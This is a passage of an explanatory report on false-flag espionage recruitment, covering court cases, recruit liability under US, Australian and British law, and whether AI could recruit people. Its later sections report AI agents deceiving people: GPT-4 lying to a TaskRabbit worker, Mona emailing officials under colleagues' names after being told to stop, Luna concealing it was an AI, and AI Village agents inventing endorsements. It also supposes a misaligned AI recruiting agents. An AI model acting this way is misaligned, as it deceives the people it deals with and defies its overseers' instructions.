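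These stings work well, but they are weak evidence of how easily a false-flag recruiter could win over an ordinary person. Pitts had already spied, and Laatsch had already offered to. Prosecutors did not allege that Nozette had done either for Israel, but he had told a colleague that if the United States tried to jail him, he would go abroad and tell another government everything he knew. The FBI chose all three because they seemed willing to spy, so it only had to convince them that they were dealing with a foreign government.

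### What each disguise can obtain

Recruiters who pose as employers mostly obtain information, and they work slowly. The one who posed as a researcher to Zhao was in effect a paying customer, and paid him 14 times over 21 months. The consultancies in the previous section begin by asking for a trial report and work up to the questions that matter. A recruiter who poses as an official can make the demand at once. The schools in Lima acted on an email, and a frightened pensioner can set fire to a bank within days of the first phone call.

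The difference has a lot to do with what the recruit thinks he is doing. Most people would refuse to set fire to a building for $1,000 because they know it is a crime, but someone who thinks he is working for the FSB may believe that it is lawful and that refusing is the real risk. The false official can also justify secrecy, since people expect an investigation to be confidential. He can forbid his recruit to talk to relatives or the bank, who are most likely to tell him to hang up, while an employer who did the same would arouse suspicion.

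But money can buy physical acts too. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, has documented at least 31 plots inside Israel by Israelis whom Iran recruited, mostly online. Some of these recruits sprayed graffiti, lit fires or gathered basic information about military bases, according to The Cipher Brief. Israeli indictments generally describe payment for such tasks, not orders from someone posing as a policeman. None of the plots led to a successful assassination or targeted attack. Recruiters therefore don't have to pose as police to get someone to light a fire, but doing so seems to work faster and to reach people who would never have done it for money.

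At the other extreme, a recruiter posing as a researcher can approach almost anyone, but he usually can't ask for anything illegal or even inconvenient. An expert who would report a stranger for offering cash for secrets will explain American policy for an hour, probably with pleasure, to someone he takes for a polite colleague.

How long a disguise lasts depends less on which of the three it is than on whether the recruiter borrowed it or made it up. People believed the false Jenny Town and the false FSB officer at once because both used the authority of someone real, but a single call to 38 North or the FSB would have exposed them. Mia Clark had no such authority and had to earn trust with salaries, but there was no real Mia Clark whom anyone could call to check.

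Fear is also a poor way to get skilled work. A frightened person can carry a parcel or light a match, but is unlikely to write a thoughtful report. The suspected North Korean operators got full reports from some analysts simply by commissioning them.

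## What do recruits know, and does ignorance excuse them?

Some of the analysts who wrote for the Jenny Town impersonator apparently suspected nothing until someone told them. Korbein Schultz, an American soldier, had good reason to be suspicious within a month but carried on for more than a year. Most recruits in court files resemble Schultz, partly because prosecutors rarely charge people who knew nothing.

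### How a recruit comes to suspect

Schultz was an Army intelligence analyst. In 2022, shortly after he received a top-secret clearance, someone contacted him through a freelance work site, claiming to live in Hong Kong and to be a client from a geopolitical consulting firm. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), lists the client's requests and their dates.

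In late June, the client first asked Schultz for an article on the war in Ukraine's lessons for defending Taiwan, which a defence magazine might also have commissioned. Schultz sent a draft on 6 July and received $200. Six days later the client asked for documents that were not open-source, and said that open-source material would earn less. On 27 July the client offered more for "internal-only" material and discussed how to communicate without leaving a trace. Two days later, they talked about labelling the payments "car customization". On 2 August the client told Schultz that the material must not be available on the internet, and "if there is classification level, the best".

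The client went from buying a $200 essay to requesting secrets in 27 days. Each request went only a little further than the one before, so Schultz never faced a single large decision. The client never named a government in the exchanges the indictment describes, but Schultz seems to have understood what kind of work it was. He wrote that he wished he could be "Jason Bourne", a fictional CIA assassin. In August 2023 he and the client discussed the arrests of two US Navy sailors accused of passing military information to Chinese intelligence, one of whom was presumably Wenheng Zhao. The client advised more caution. A month later Schultz wrote that after his overseas deployment they could "start back working!"

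Schultz received about $42,000 in some 14 payments. He pleaded guilty to all the charges in August 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to 84 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy* states that he "suspected" the client had links with the Chinese government. When he was sentenced, the department wrote that he "believed" it. Under some laws, a recruit's guilt would depend on whether he suspected or believed this, but the difference did not matter for the crimes Schultz admitted.

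Schultz had little to lose by asking who the client was in the first week, when he had written only one essay. But he had few grounds for suspicion then, and by the time he had plenty, he had already sent restricted documents. If he had asked at that point and learned that the client was China, he would have had to stop, report himself or continue knowingly.

Government of Canada guidance says recruiters may want to preserve "plausible deniability", which matters most once a recruit has stopped believing the disguise. He can still tell the cover story to the police, his wife or himself, and the recruiter needs him only not to question it. The guidance gives no example of a recruiter who reasoned this way, so the motive is an inference, though a sensible one.

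### A recruit who recognised the method

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who spoke Mandarin and had worked in China, was much better placed than Schultz to see through a disguise. According to the FBI agent Stephen Green in *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory* (2017), a Chinese recruiter contacted Mallory on a social media site in February 2017, interviewed him by telephone and introduced him to a potential client. The client claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a real think tank that the city government runs and largely funds. The FBI believes that Chinese intelligence officers use it as cover. Mallory therefore knew from the start that he was dealing with a Chinese state institution, and the client lied only about which part of the state he worked for.

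Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and April and received $25,000 in cash, which he said was his daily consulting rate plus expenses. On the second trip, the client, who used the name Michael Yang, gave him a phone for secret messages and taught him to use it. Mallory told the FBI that his training made the signs of an intelligence operation easy to spot, and that a legitimate company would not behave that way. At his trial, he argued that he had thought Yang was a headhunter. He said he grew suspicious only when Yang asked about future American policy towards China and whether Mallory could get a job in the Trump administration, Courthouse News reported.

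He also reported the contact himself. In March he asked former colleagues to put him in touch with a department at a US government agency, but they did not arrange it. He tried again in April, after customs officers in Chicago found an undeclared $16,500 in his luggage. On 12 May he told an official at the agency that he now believed the men in Shanghai worked for Chinese intelligence.

By then he had sent them secrets. In a message of 3 May he said he had blacked out part of a page to hide its top-secret marking. Two days later he told Yang that Yang wanted information, whereas "my object is to be paid for". On 24 May he showed the phone to FBI agents and was surprised to see old messages on the screen, because he had expected the history to be deleted. He said he had only been stringing Yang along. The FBI later found four documents on the phone, three of them classified.

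The jury did not believe Mallory and convicted him in 2018. The judge then acquitted him on two of the counts, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Tosses Two Charges Against Convicted Spy*, but the remaining counts were serious enough to bring a 20-year sentence. His early request to former colleagues could mean that he wanted to report an approach or that he was preparing an excuse, but the messages about payment are hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Mallory had seen through the false identity by early May at the latest, but he could still use it in his defense.

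### The consultant who invented his sources

Alexander Csergo, an Australian IT consultant, was running a business in Shanghai in November 2021 when a woman who claimed to be from a Chinese think tank wrote to him on LinkedIn. He later met two people he knew only as Ken and Evelyn. They paid him in envelopes of cash for reports on subjects such as lithium mining, German politics and Australia's defence arrangements. Some meetings took place in empty cafés, and he suspected someone had cleared them, according to Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026). The payments rose from about $1,000 to more than $6,000.

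Csergo's reports were mostly plagiarised. He claimed to have interviewed experts including Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, but Rudd told the court that they had never met or spoken. Bolza and Wark, in *Australian businessman a Chinese spy asset, jury finds*, quote Csergo's explanation to the police: "You just keep it at the BS level." He said he had cooperated because the Chinese had him under surveillance. The prosecutor replied that Csergo could have told the Australian authorities but didn't because he planned to return to China and continue. His fabrications make it unlikely that he was eager to help Beijing, but they don't show what he knew, since consultants sometimes cheat honest clients too.

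In March 2026 a jury convicted Csergo of reckless foreign interference, and in September Judge Craig Smith sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Country News' *Spiral from LinkedIn to jail time for China spy asset* reports that the judge found Csergo had known between May and December 2022 that he was helping Chinese operatives. The judge did not find it proven that Csergo was reckless from the first message, because spotting intelligence operatives on LinkedIn "requires training on what to look for". Courts rarely put dates on a recruit's knowledge. On these findings, Csergo may have started out innocent but knew about six months later that he was helping Chinese operatives.

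Csergo was convicted even though his reports were worthless and he had provided nothing classified. Prosecutors argued that the relationship, and the people he knew, were valuable. According to Bolza, in *Mum sobs as Chinese spy asset loses bid to stay on bail*, the prosecutor said Csergo would have faced a different charge if he had provided classified material. Csergo said after the verdict that he would appeal.

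### The same three reports under three countries' laws

FDD notes that the United States punishes people who knowingly hand over sensitive information, while Chinese fronts can also recruit people who believe the consultant is genuine. This is broadly true, but how much a recruit must know to be guilty depends on the offence and the country.

In an invented case, a former defence official writes three reports at home for a consultancy that is a front for a foreign intelligence service. She writes the first from newspapers and notices nothing wrong. For the second, the firm asks what her old colleagues are saying in private. The payment comes from a stranger's account, and she begins to suspect that the client is a foreign government. For the third, the firm asks for the contents of a secret plan she once worked on. She is now almost certain that her suspicion is right, and when the recruiter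 starts to explain who the client is, she stops him.

Yeo pleaded guilty to the American foreign-agent offence, section 951 of the federal criminal code. The section defines an agent as someone who agrees to work under a foreign government's direction or control, and nobody can agree to that without knowing that the government is involved. But American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so suspicion alone is not enough. The former official meets the test when she interrupts the recruiter, but probably not before. Section 951 also exempts legal commercial transactions, which could give her a further defence for the first two reports.

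A recruit who learns the truth and continues cannot use their initial ignorance as a defence. Yuanjun Tang, a Chinese dissident in New York, wanted to visit his ailing parents in China, and a man offered to arrange it. Tang's lawyer said Tang learned that the man was a spy only when he arrived. Tang then informed on fellow activists for years and pleaded guilty to a foreign-agent charge. In November 2026 a judge gave him three years' probation, although prosecutors had asked for five years in prison (Neumeister 2026, *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US*).

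The American espionage statutes depend less on the client's identity. Section 793, which Schultz admitted conspiring to break, makes it a crime to pass national defence information to "any person not entitled to receive it", if the giver has reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The information need not be classified, and the documents Schultz sent were not. A genuine consultancy isn't entitled to a secret war plan either, so the former official would be guilty over the third report even if she still believed the firm was real. Section 794, under which Mallory was charged, covers deliveries to a foreign government or to its representatives or citizens, and carries a sentence of up to life.

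Australia's offence of reckless foreign interference carries up to 15 years in prison. Recruits are reckless only if they are aware of a substantial risk that their conduct will support a foreign principal's intelligence activities, or cause one of several other listed harms, and take that risk without justification. Some of the conduct must also be covert or deceptive. The former official could be guilty from the second report onwards if she hid something about the work. Associated Press' *Australian jury convicts Sydney business consultant over deals with suspected Chinese spies* (2026) describes Csergo as someone who "should have suspected" that his contacts were spies, but the offence does not cover a careless person who never thought of the possibility.

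Under section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence if her conduct may materially help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in the UK, and she knows this or "ought reasonably to know" it. She can therefore be guilty even if she suspected nothing. A jury must judge what she ought to have known from the other facts she knew. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

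| | US: acting as a foreign agent | US: disclosing defence information | Australia: reckless interference | Britain: assisting a foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report: newspapers, no suspicion | No | No | No | No |
| Second report: private remarks, some suspicion | Probably not | Only if the remarks include defence information | Probably, if part of the work was covert | Probably |
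| Third report: secret plan, deliberate ignorance | Probably | Yes | Yes, if part of the work was covert | Yes |

Australian and British law would differ most if the same woman were more trusting, and noticed the stranger's account and the prying questions but never thought of espionage. In Australia she would not be reckless, because she was unaware of the risk. In Britain a jury could still convict her if it thought a reasonable person who knew those facts would have realised. But she would not be responsible for facts she never learned, such as that the firm's address does not exist. The British test therefore gives a recruit some reason not to look things up, though ignoring what she has already seen would not protect her.

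Critics think such laws catch the wrong people. World Socialist Web Site's *Australian businessman jailed for “reckless” foreign interference* (2026) argues that they can be used against anyone who supplies information to a foreigner, even if the information is worthless, and notes that prosecutors dropped their allegation that Csergo had harmed national security. The site opposes the laws altogether, but its concern has some basis, since researchers and consultants often write for foreign clients and the judge accepted that an untrained person might not recognise a spy on LinkedIn.

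On the other side, the recruiter designs the disguise so that the recruit never quite knows whom he serves. If only knowledge counted, a recruit who cooperated fully and asked no questions would be the safest from prosecution. That seems the stronger argument in cases like Schultz's, where the client was asking for classified documents. It is weaker for a first report from public sources, and Judge Smith's refusal to date Csergo's recklessness from the first message suggests that courts can tell the two apart. Official warnings also affect the British test, because a clearance holder who has been briefed on fake consultancies ought to realise sooner than other people.

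### What if the principal is an AI?

None of these recruits worked for an AI, so what follows is reasoning from the wording of the statutes and not settled law. If a government used an AI as its recruiter, nothing above would change, because the government would still be the principal. But suppose the client behind the three reports is a misaligned AI that serves no state. Then there is no foreign government, which the foreign-agent offence requires, and no foreign intelligence service, which the British offence requires. Australia's offence requires a "foreign principal", a term that covers governments and some other bodies, such as terrorist organisations, but not an AI acting alone. The Australian Federal Police's *Two further Chinese nationals charged with foreign interference in Canberra* (2026) reports that police used this offence in February 2026 to charge two Chinese nationals with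 covertly collecting information about a Buddhist association in Canberra.

A recruit who knew whom she was working for could therefore be in a better legal position than one who only has suspicions today. Someone who knowingly wrote reports from public sources for an AI that had escaped its developers' control might commit no offence, while the same work for Beijing could bring up to ten years in an American prison. The AI could also truthfully say no if the former official asked the most natural question, whether she was working for a foreign government.

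An AI that posed as a state would leave its recruits more exposed to prosecution. Gregory Justice, a satellite engineer in California, sold military secrets to an undercover FBI agent he took for a Russian spy, and was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer who sold military secrets to phony Russian spy sentenced* (2017). Someone who thought an AI was Russia could presumably also be charged with attempted espionage. The British Act goes further, since intending to benefit a foreign power is enough for several of its offences. A recruit who only suspected that he was working for a state would be harder to convict of an attempt in Australia, where the charge generally requires intention or knowledge, and recklessness is not enough.

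If Schultz's client had been an AI, some of the charges against him might still have applied. The bribery charge probably would have, because it depends on an official accepting something in return for breaking his duty, whoever pays him. It would not cover a former official or the employee of a private company. The three charges of exporting technical data without a licence would depend on whether the files left the country or reached a foreigner, and perhaps neither would have happened if the AI was running on a server in Virginia.

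Schultz's two conspiracy charges would be harder to sustain. A conspiracy needs at least two people who really agree, and American courts have held that a person can't conspire with an undercover government agent alone, since the agent only pretends to agree. A court might well reason that an AI is not a second person either. But Schultz had drawn in a fellow soldier, who sent him a paper, and a human accomplice like that could be the second person if he knew enough.

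Prosecutors could instead charge him directly with disclosing defence information. His lawyer might argue that an AI is not "any person" under section 793, because federal law defines "person" to include companies and individuals but not software. This defence seems weak if he thought he was writing to a human consultant, since the statute also covers attempts.

Laws against theft and damage depend even less on who the principal is. American trade secret law covers an employee who steals a secret for the economic benefit of "anyone" other than its owner, though a lawyer could dispute whether "anyone" includes an AI. Arson is a crime no matter who asks for it. Britain's new sabotage offence requires a link to a foreign power, but its older criminal damage law does not.

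Computer misuse is less straightforward. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to open the files, whatever his reason. A recruit would have the same defence if she copied files she was entitled to open, but not if she broke into other files or installed something harmful.

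When someone uses an innocent person to commit a crime, the law normally treats the one who gave the orders as the offender. If the recruit didn't know what he was part of, the blame therefore falls on the intermediary or the officer behind him. If the orders originated with an AI, there is no such person to charge. Prosecutors might look at the company that built or ran the system, but they would have to show that someone there had committed an offence of their own, and the company might have been deceived as thoroughly as the recruit.

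## How well can AI play the employer, the researcher or the official?

Unless an AI could do the recruiter's work by itself, a prosecutor would still have a human offender to charge. Most of the evidence so far concerns whether AI can produce a convincing website, which is a separate question from whether people will act on it or whether an AI will set up such a deception without being told to.

### How human recruiters already use AI

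In June 2025 OpenAI banned Chinese-speaking operators who had posed as a consultancy and as journalists. They had mostly used ChatGPT to write and translate. One of their fronts, Visionary Advisory Group, claimed to be a consultancy in Turkey. The operators had ChatGPT translate the firm's instructions from Chinese into English. The firm wanted information about American economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview, more than Wes Bryant received for a whole report. The operators also had ChatGPT translate offers to pay for classified documents. The other two fronts, Focus Lens News and BrightWave Media Europe, posed as news organisations. ChatGPT wrote posts and biographies for the X accounts of all three.

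The purpose of these fronts is unusually clear because the operators described them, in text that OpenAI could read, as cover for collecting intelligence. The X accounts attracted few real readers, and OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether anyone gave the operators information.

As with the Latin American research centre, people ran the operation. They decided what to ask and what to pay, and the AI helped them avoid the clumsy English that often gives foreign recruiters away. Scammers use AI the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who had ChatGPT write messages, including fake job offers, that might seem "less obviously non-native" than older scams.

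### Names, faces and websites

An AI can invent a person in seconds, and one did so without being asked for a fictional character. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue goals that the organisers set. When the organisers prompted agents to create a personal website, OpenAI's o3 model made up a person, "Alex Doe", to put on it. The same model often filled gaps with plausible invented details and later treated them as real, apparently because it had forgotten making them up.

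Faces are no harder to generate, as the AI-generated photographs on the 13 seized sites showed. Building websites is routine work for current AI agents. Agents in the AI Village built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and a daily word puzzle, both more complex than the few pages a sham consultancy needs. An AI might also avoid some of the mistakes that human operators make, such as the Chinese menu item on the contact page of Visionary Advisory Group's English site. It was the only Chinese text on the domain.

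A persona's past is much harder to generate. The X account of Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers and dated from 2014, which made it look established. But its owner had posted for only three days that year, under a different name, and the account was then inactive until mid-2024. OpenAI considers that typical of a hijacked and reused account. The operators of the 13 sites presumably stole real people's identities for a similar reason. An invented analyst has no former colleagues and no degree in a university's records, so an AI would also have to steal an identity to create a persona with those things.

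### Can people tell from the messages?

A recruiter who works by message has to hold a conversation without giving himself away. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) measured how well AI does this in a study of 284 participants, some of them psychology students and the rest from an online research panel. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games, far more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from guessing. They chose ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check that people could spot an obvious machine, in 23 per cent.

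GPT-4.5 managed this only with a detailed prompt, which told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the researchers gave it background information but told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36 per cent of its games. *Who are you?* (2026), a later paper on AI imitation, also stresses that such results depend strongly on the prompt. A capable AI could presumably write itself a persona, but the one that worked in this test would not suit a defence consultant. But GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and its successors can probably do better.

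In 19 per cent of games, interrogators asked directly whether their partner was human. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how their partner would react, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few people would try either on a prospective employer. Most interrogators relied on small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

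Real recruitment is easier for the AI than the game in one way, because an applicant has no particular reason to wonder whether a consultant is a machine and no human to compare it with. It is harder in another, because it can last much longer. A typical game lasted only eight messages, while Yeo corresponded with the security specialist for five years, and a recruit who writes several reports will refer back to earlier conversations. When agents in the AI Village wrote to journalists about their puzzle, most began accurately but drifted from the facts after five to ten emails, which gives some reason to doubt that they could have kept a story straight for years.

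Research on phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get people to open a link or give up a password, offers better evidence that people act on what an AI writes. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation were as effective as emails written by communications professionals. This finding is most relevant to recruiters who pose as colleagues or officials, because their messages also rely on the reader's trust in an institution. However, a recruit has to do much more than click a link.

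Some of the newest experiments measure opinions instead of behaviour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares how suspicious people find real phishing emails and AI-written ones based on a target's social media posts. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varies the amount of workplace detail in AI-written messages and asks people what they would do if they received them. Its participants knew that the messages were simulated phishing. Their answers help show which details sound convincing, but people who are looking for a trick are a poor guide to how an analyst who has just lost his job and hopes the offer is real would react.

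### Voice and video

AI is less convincing when it speaks. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested 11 speech systems. In English, judges thought the best one was human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people. In Chinese, the figures were 37 and 70 per cent. On these figures, an AI that telephoned recruits and claimed to be human would often make them suspicious. But the judges also mistook some real people for machines, especially in Chinese, so a recruit who thinks a voice sounds artificial may be wrong.

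An AI recruiter may not need to pass for human. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, describes a 2025 field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, advertised in 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

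Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer than those who spoke to a human. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes that the main estimates compare the 53,660 applications that went directly to either the AI or a human. The AI interviews also led to 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more staying at least 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

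The applicants' reactions matter more to the question of disguise than the hiring figures do. Applicants accepted offers at a similar rate whether an AI or a person had interviewed them, and gave the interview and the recruiter similar ratings. They found the AI's voice "significantly less natural", and technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Even so, nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient. This is strong evidence that people looking for entry-level work will talk to an AI recruiter and take the job afterwards, but weaker evidence about a retired diplomat, who may expect a consultancy to send a person.

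Live video is harder to assess. In 2024 the engineering company Arup confirmed that fraudsters had used fake voices and images to deceive it. An employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference with what appeared to be colleagues. People planned that fraud, and it does not show that an AI agent could keep up a fake face on video through an unscripted interview. A recruiter can often avoid a live interview, though, since some of the fake consultancies in the Five Eyes bulletin skipped it.

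### Money and legal papers

An AI agent can spend money that somebody has given it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email whose sender introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance". According to the email, the agent had a server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, presumably because the operator thought it might try. The email is the only source for this, and a person could have written it as a joke.

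An ordinary bank account is a bigger obstacle, because banks check who their customers are. These checks can fail. The operators of the 13 sites paid recruits from online accounts in the names of fictitious people. But an AI would still need someone's identity documents, or forged ones, to pass the checks. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no proof of identity, although some recruits would find it odd for a consultancy to pay that way.

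Some people are willing to lend their identities for money. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Eight of the tasks they examined asked workers to create accounts for someone else, one of which offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Another task paid $60 an hour for an engineer to pose as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings. Human fraudsters may well have posted all of these tasks, but a verified identity and a live human face, which the tasks required, are the two things hardest for an AI to supply.

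An AI can complete an official form that requires only information, but a person has to provide any proof of identity. In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and handed the business to an agent called Mona, which applied for the necessary permits. Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification (Willison, 2026). The police first returned the application for revision because Mona had enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen.

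A front can work without much of this. Yeo's consultancy had a borrowed name, a website and a Gmail address, and it still attracted résumés. The parts of the role compare as follows.

| Part | What an AI agent can do alone | What still takes a person or a stolen identity |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and photographs | Invent a name, a biography and a face | A career or account history that others can confirm |
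| Website and documents | Build the site and draft contracts | A signature that binds a real person or company |
| Correspondence | Write fluently and pass for human in short exchanges | Possibly supervision, to keep the story consistent for months |
| Live voice | Interview applicants as an acknowledged AI | Probably a human voice, if the recruit must believe the caller is human |
| Live video | Unclear | A human face, if the recruit insists on a long, unscripted call |
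| Payment | Spend from a wallet or an account that someone has provided | Opening an account that requires proof of identity |
| Legal registration | Complete forms and obtain some permits | Leases, employment contracts and anything that needs official identification |

### AI agents that have enlisted people

The best-known case dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, evaluators from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether it could acquire resources and get around obstacles. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

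The evaluators set up the task, asked GPT-4 to reason aloud and carried out its steps on the web. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and came up with the excuse. It therefore lied to a real worker, but it did not recruit someone on its own initiative.

Andon Labs' agents needed less help to hire people. In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that Luna concluded the shop needed staff, advertised the job on Indeed and other sites, and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. It sometimes offered people the job after about three minutes, but it rejected others with impressive computer science degrees because they had never worked in a shop. The founders said they watched the hiring without intervening.

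Luna did not say in the job advertisement that an AI ran the shop. According to RetailWire, it reasoned that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Andon Labs reported that Luna told candidates it was an AI when they asked directly, but did not always mention it first. Some candidates may therefore have been interviewed without knowing. Luna withheld the fact for the same reason that a false-flag recruiter lies about his principal, but it did not give candidates a false principal. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay.

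Luna relied on people more than the headlines about an AI boss suggest, since people had signed the lease and given it its instructions. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's own voice, describes it making dozens of decisions a day but asking "the Board" for help when it lacks a tool or is unsure of its strategy. An AI's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but a dismissal in August fits this one. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna decided to dismiss an employee who was repeatedly late, but only after Andon Labs had prompted it to review his record, and it left the conversation to a human. Another employee told the publication that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

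In Stockholm, Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed and interviewed applicants by telephone, according to Euronews (2026). It hired two baristas, whom it now manages through a messaging service. These accounts do not show what the applicants knew during the interviews. Mona also emailed the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human name. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the company told it to stop, and it then did the same thing under a different colleague's name.

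Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an AI agent using a real person's identity, because at least the second time it was acting against instructions. The officials presumably thought a person was writing to them. The case still falls short of false-flag recruitment, because the emails concerned the café's actual business, so the officials were right about which organisation they were dealing with. Mona seems to have used the person's identity only to get a quick reply.

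The agents in the AI Village persuaded hardly anyone. Over two weeks, four of Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails promoting their benefits tool to charities and their puzzle to games journalists and podcast hosts. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. One charity, Heifer International, replied, and it declined. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had tested the tool, validated it or was "deploying globally". For the puzzle, they made up testimonials from teachers and user numbers. The recommendations on Yeo's LinkedIn profile had served the same purpose, though at least some of those came from real people.

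Nobody had asked the agents to make false claims. The AI Village team says it sends them a message at the start of each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week. But it is unclear whether the agents were lying. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in their reasoning, and one agent recorded both Heifer's refusal and Heifer's supposed endorsement in the same notes, apparently without noticing the contradiction. The task did not make false claims inevitable, since all seven emails sent by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were truthful. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

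Published accounts do not establish whether the charities knew that AI agents had written to them. The programmer Rob Pike was displeased by a later email from the project thanking him for his work. That email was openly credited to "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village", according to Willison.

### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman markets itself as a site where AI can hire people. It launched in February 2026 and by July claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, faster than most people could type them.

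Some of the tasks are odd. An account called "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. Another, "Clawdia", asked someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A third, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 to anyone who would design a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied. An automated system posted seven tasks asking workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address, where software would collect them.

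Workers on the site know that an AI may be hiring them, but they cannot tell which employers are AIs. The site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task posted through a software channel. It is also unclear how much humans steered these accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were behind the apparently autonomous ones, and according to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer.

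In the site's first weeks, the typical task drew 29 applications, but employers had filled only between 1 and 3 per cent of some 12,000 places, depending on which of the study's counts one uses. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram account as it required, and received neither an acceptance nor any money. A reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site also earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor, now publishes the company's own description of more ambitious projects, including an AI-managed laundromat.

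RentAHuman also suggests that an AI might not need a false flag for small jobs. Its workers see a description of the task but not its purpose, and many apply without knowing who wants it done. If workers will take a job without knowing whom it serves, the employer doesn't need to lie about it. This would not work with an engineer who has access to a secure laboratory, because she and her employer would both want to know whom she was helping.

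No AI in these cases invented an organisation to recruit people for a purpose it was hiding from its developers. Luna kept quiet about being an AI, Mona used colleagues' names and the AI Village agents made up endorsements. These are parts of the recruiter's method, and the agents used them when they were only trying to run a shop, get a licence or promote a website. The worry that an AI with worse aims would use them too is reasonable, but it is an inference from small and mostly clumsy deceptions.

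### Would an AI admit to being one?

Some developers forbid their models to deny being AIs. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids such a denial to anyone who sincerely wants to know, even when a business has given Claude a different name and personality. If models always followed such a rule, a suspicious recruit could find out whether the recruiter was an AI by asking.

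The cases above give only anecdotal evidence of what AI agents do. Luna reportedly answered honestly when candidates asked. The agent that wrote to Schneier said in its first sentence that it was an AI, but it was following an explicit rule from its operator. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker, and Mona signed other people's names without anyone asking what it was. Jones and Bergen instructed the models in their experiment to convince people that they were human, and GPT-4.5 did so very well. This shows how much can depend on the instructions, but the experiment was a game whose players all knew the rules, so it doesn't establish that the model would deceive a job applicant.

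Even an AI that always obeyed this rule could recruit under a false flag, because the rule doesn't require it to reveal whom it works for. Suppose an applicant asks whether the interviewer from a consultancy is an AI, and it truthfully says yes. She still doesn't know who will read her report. The admission might not even put her off, since the applicants in the Philippines took jobs after talking to an AI. To protect her, the AI would also have to tell her truthfully who its client is, which it can do only if its own operator has told it the truth.

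## Which checks reveal whom a recruiter serves?

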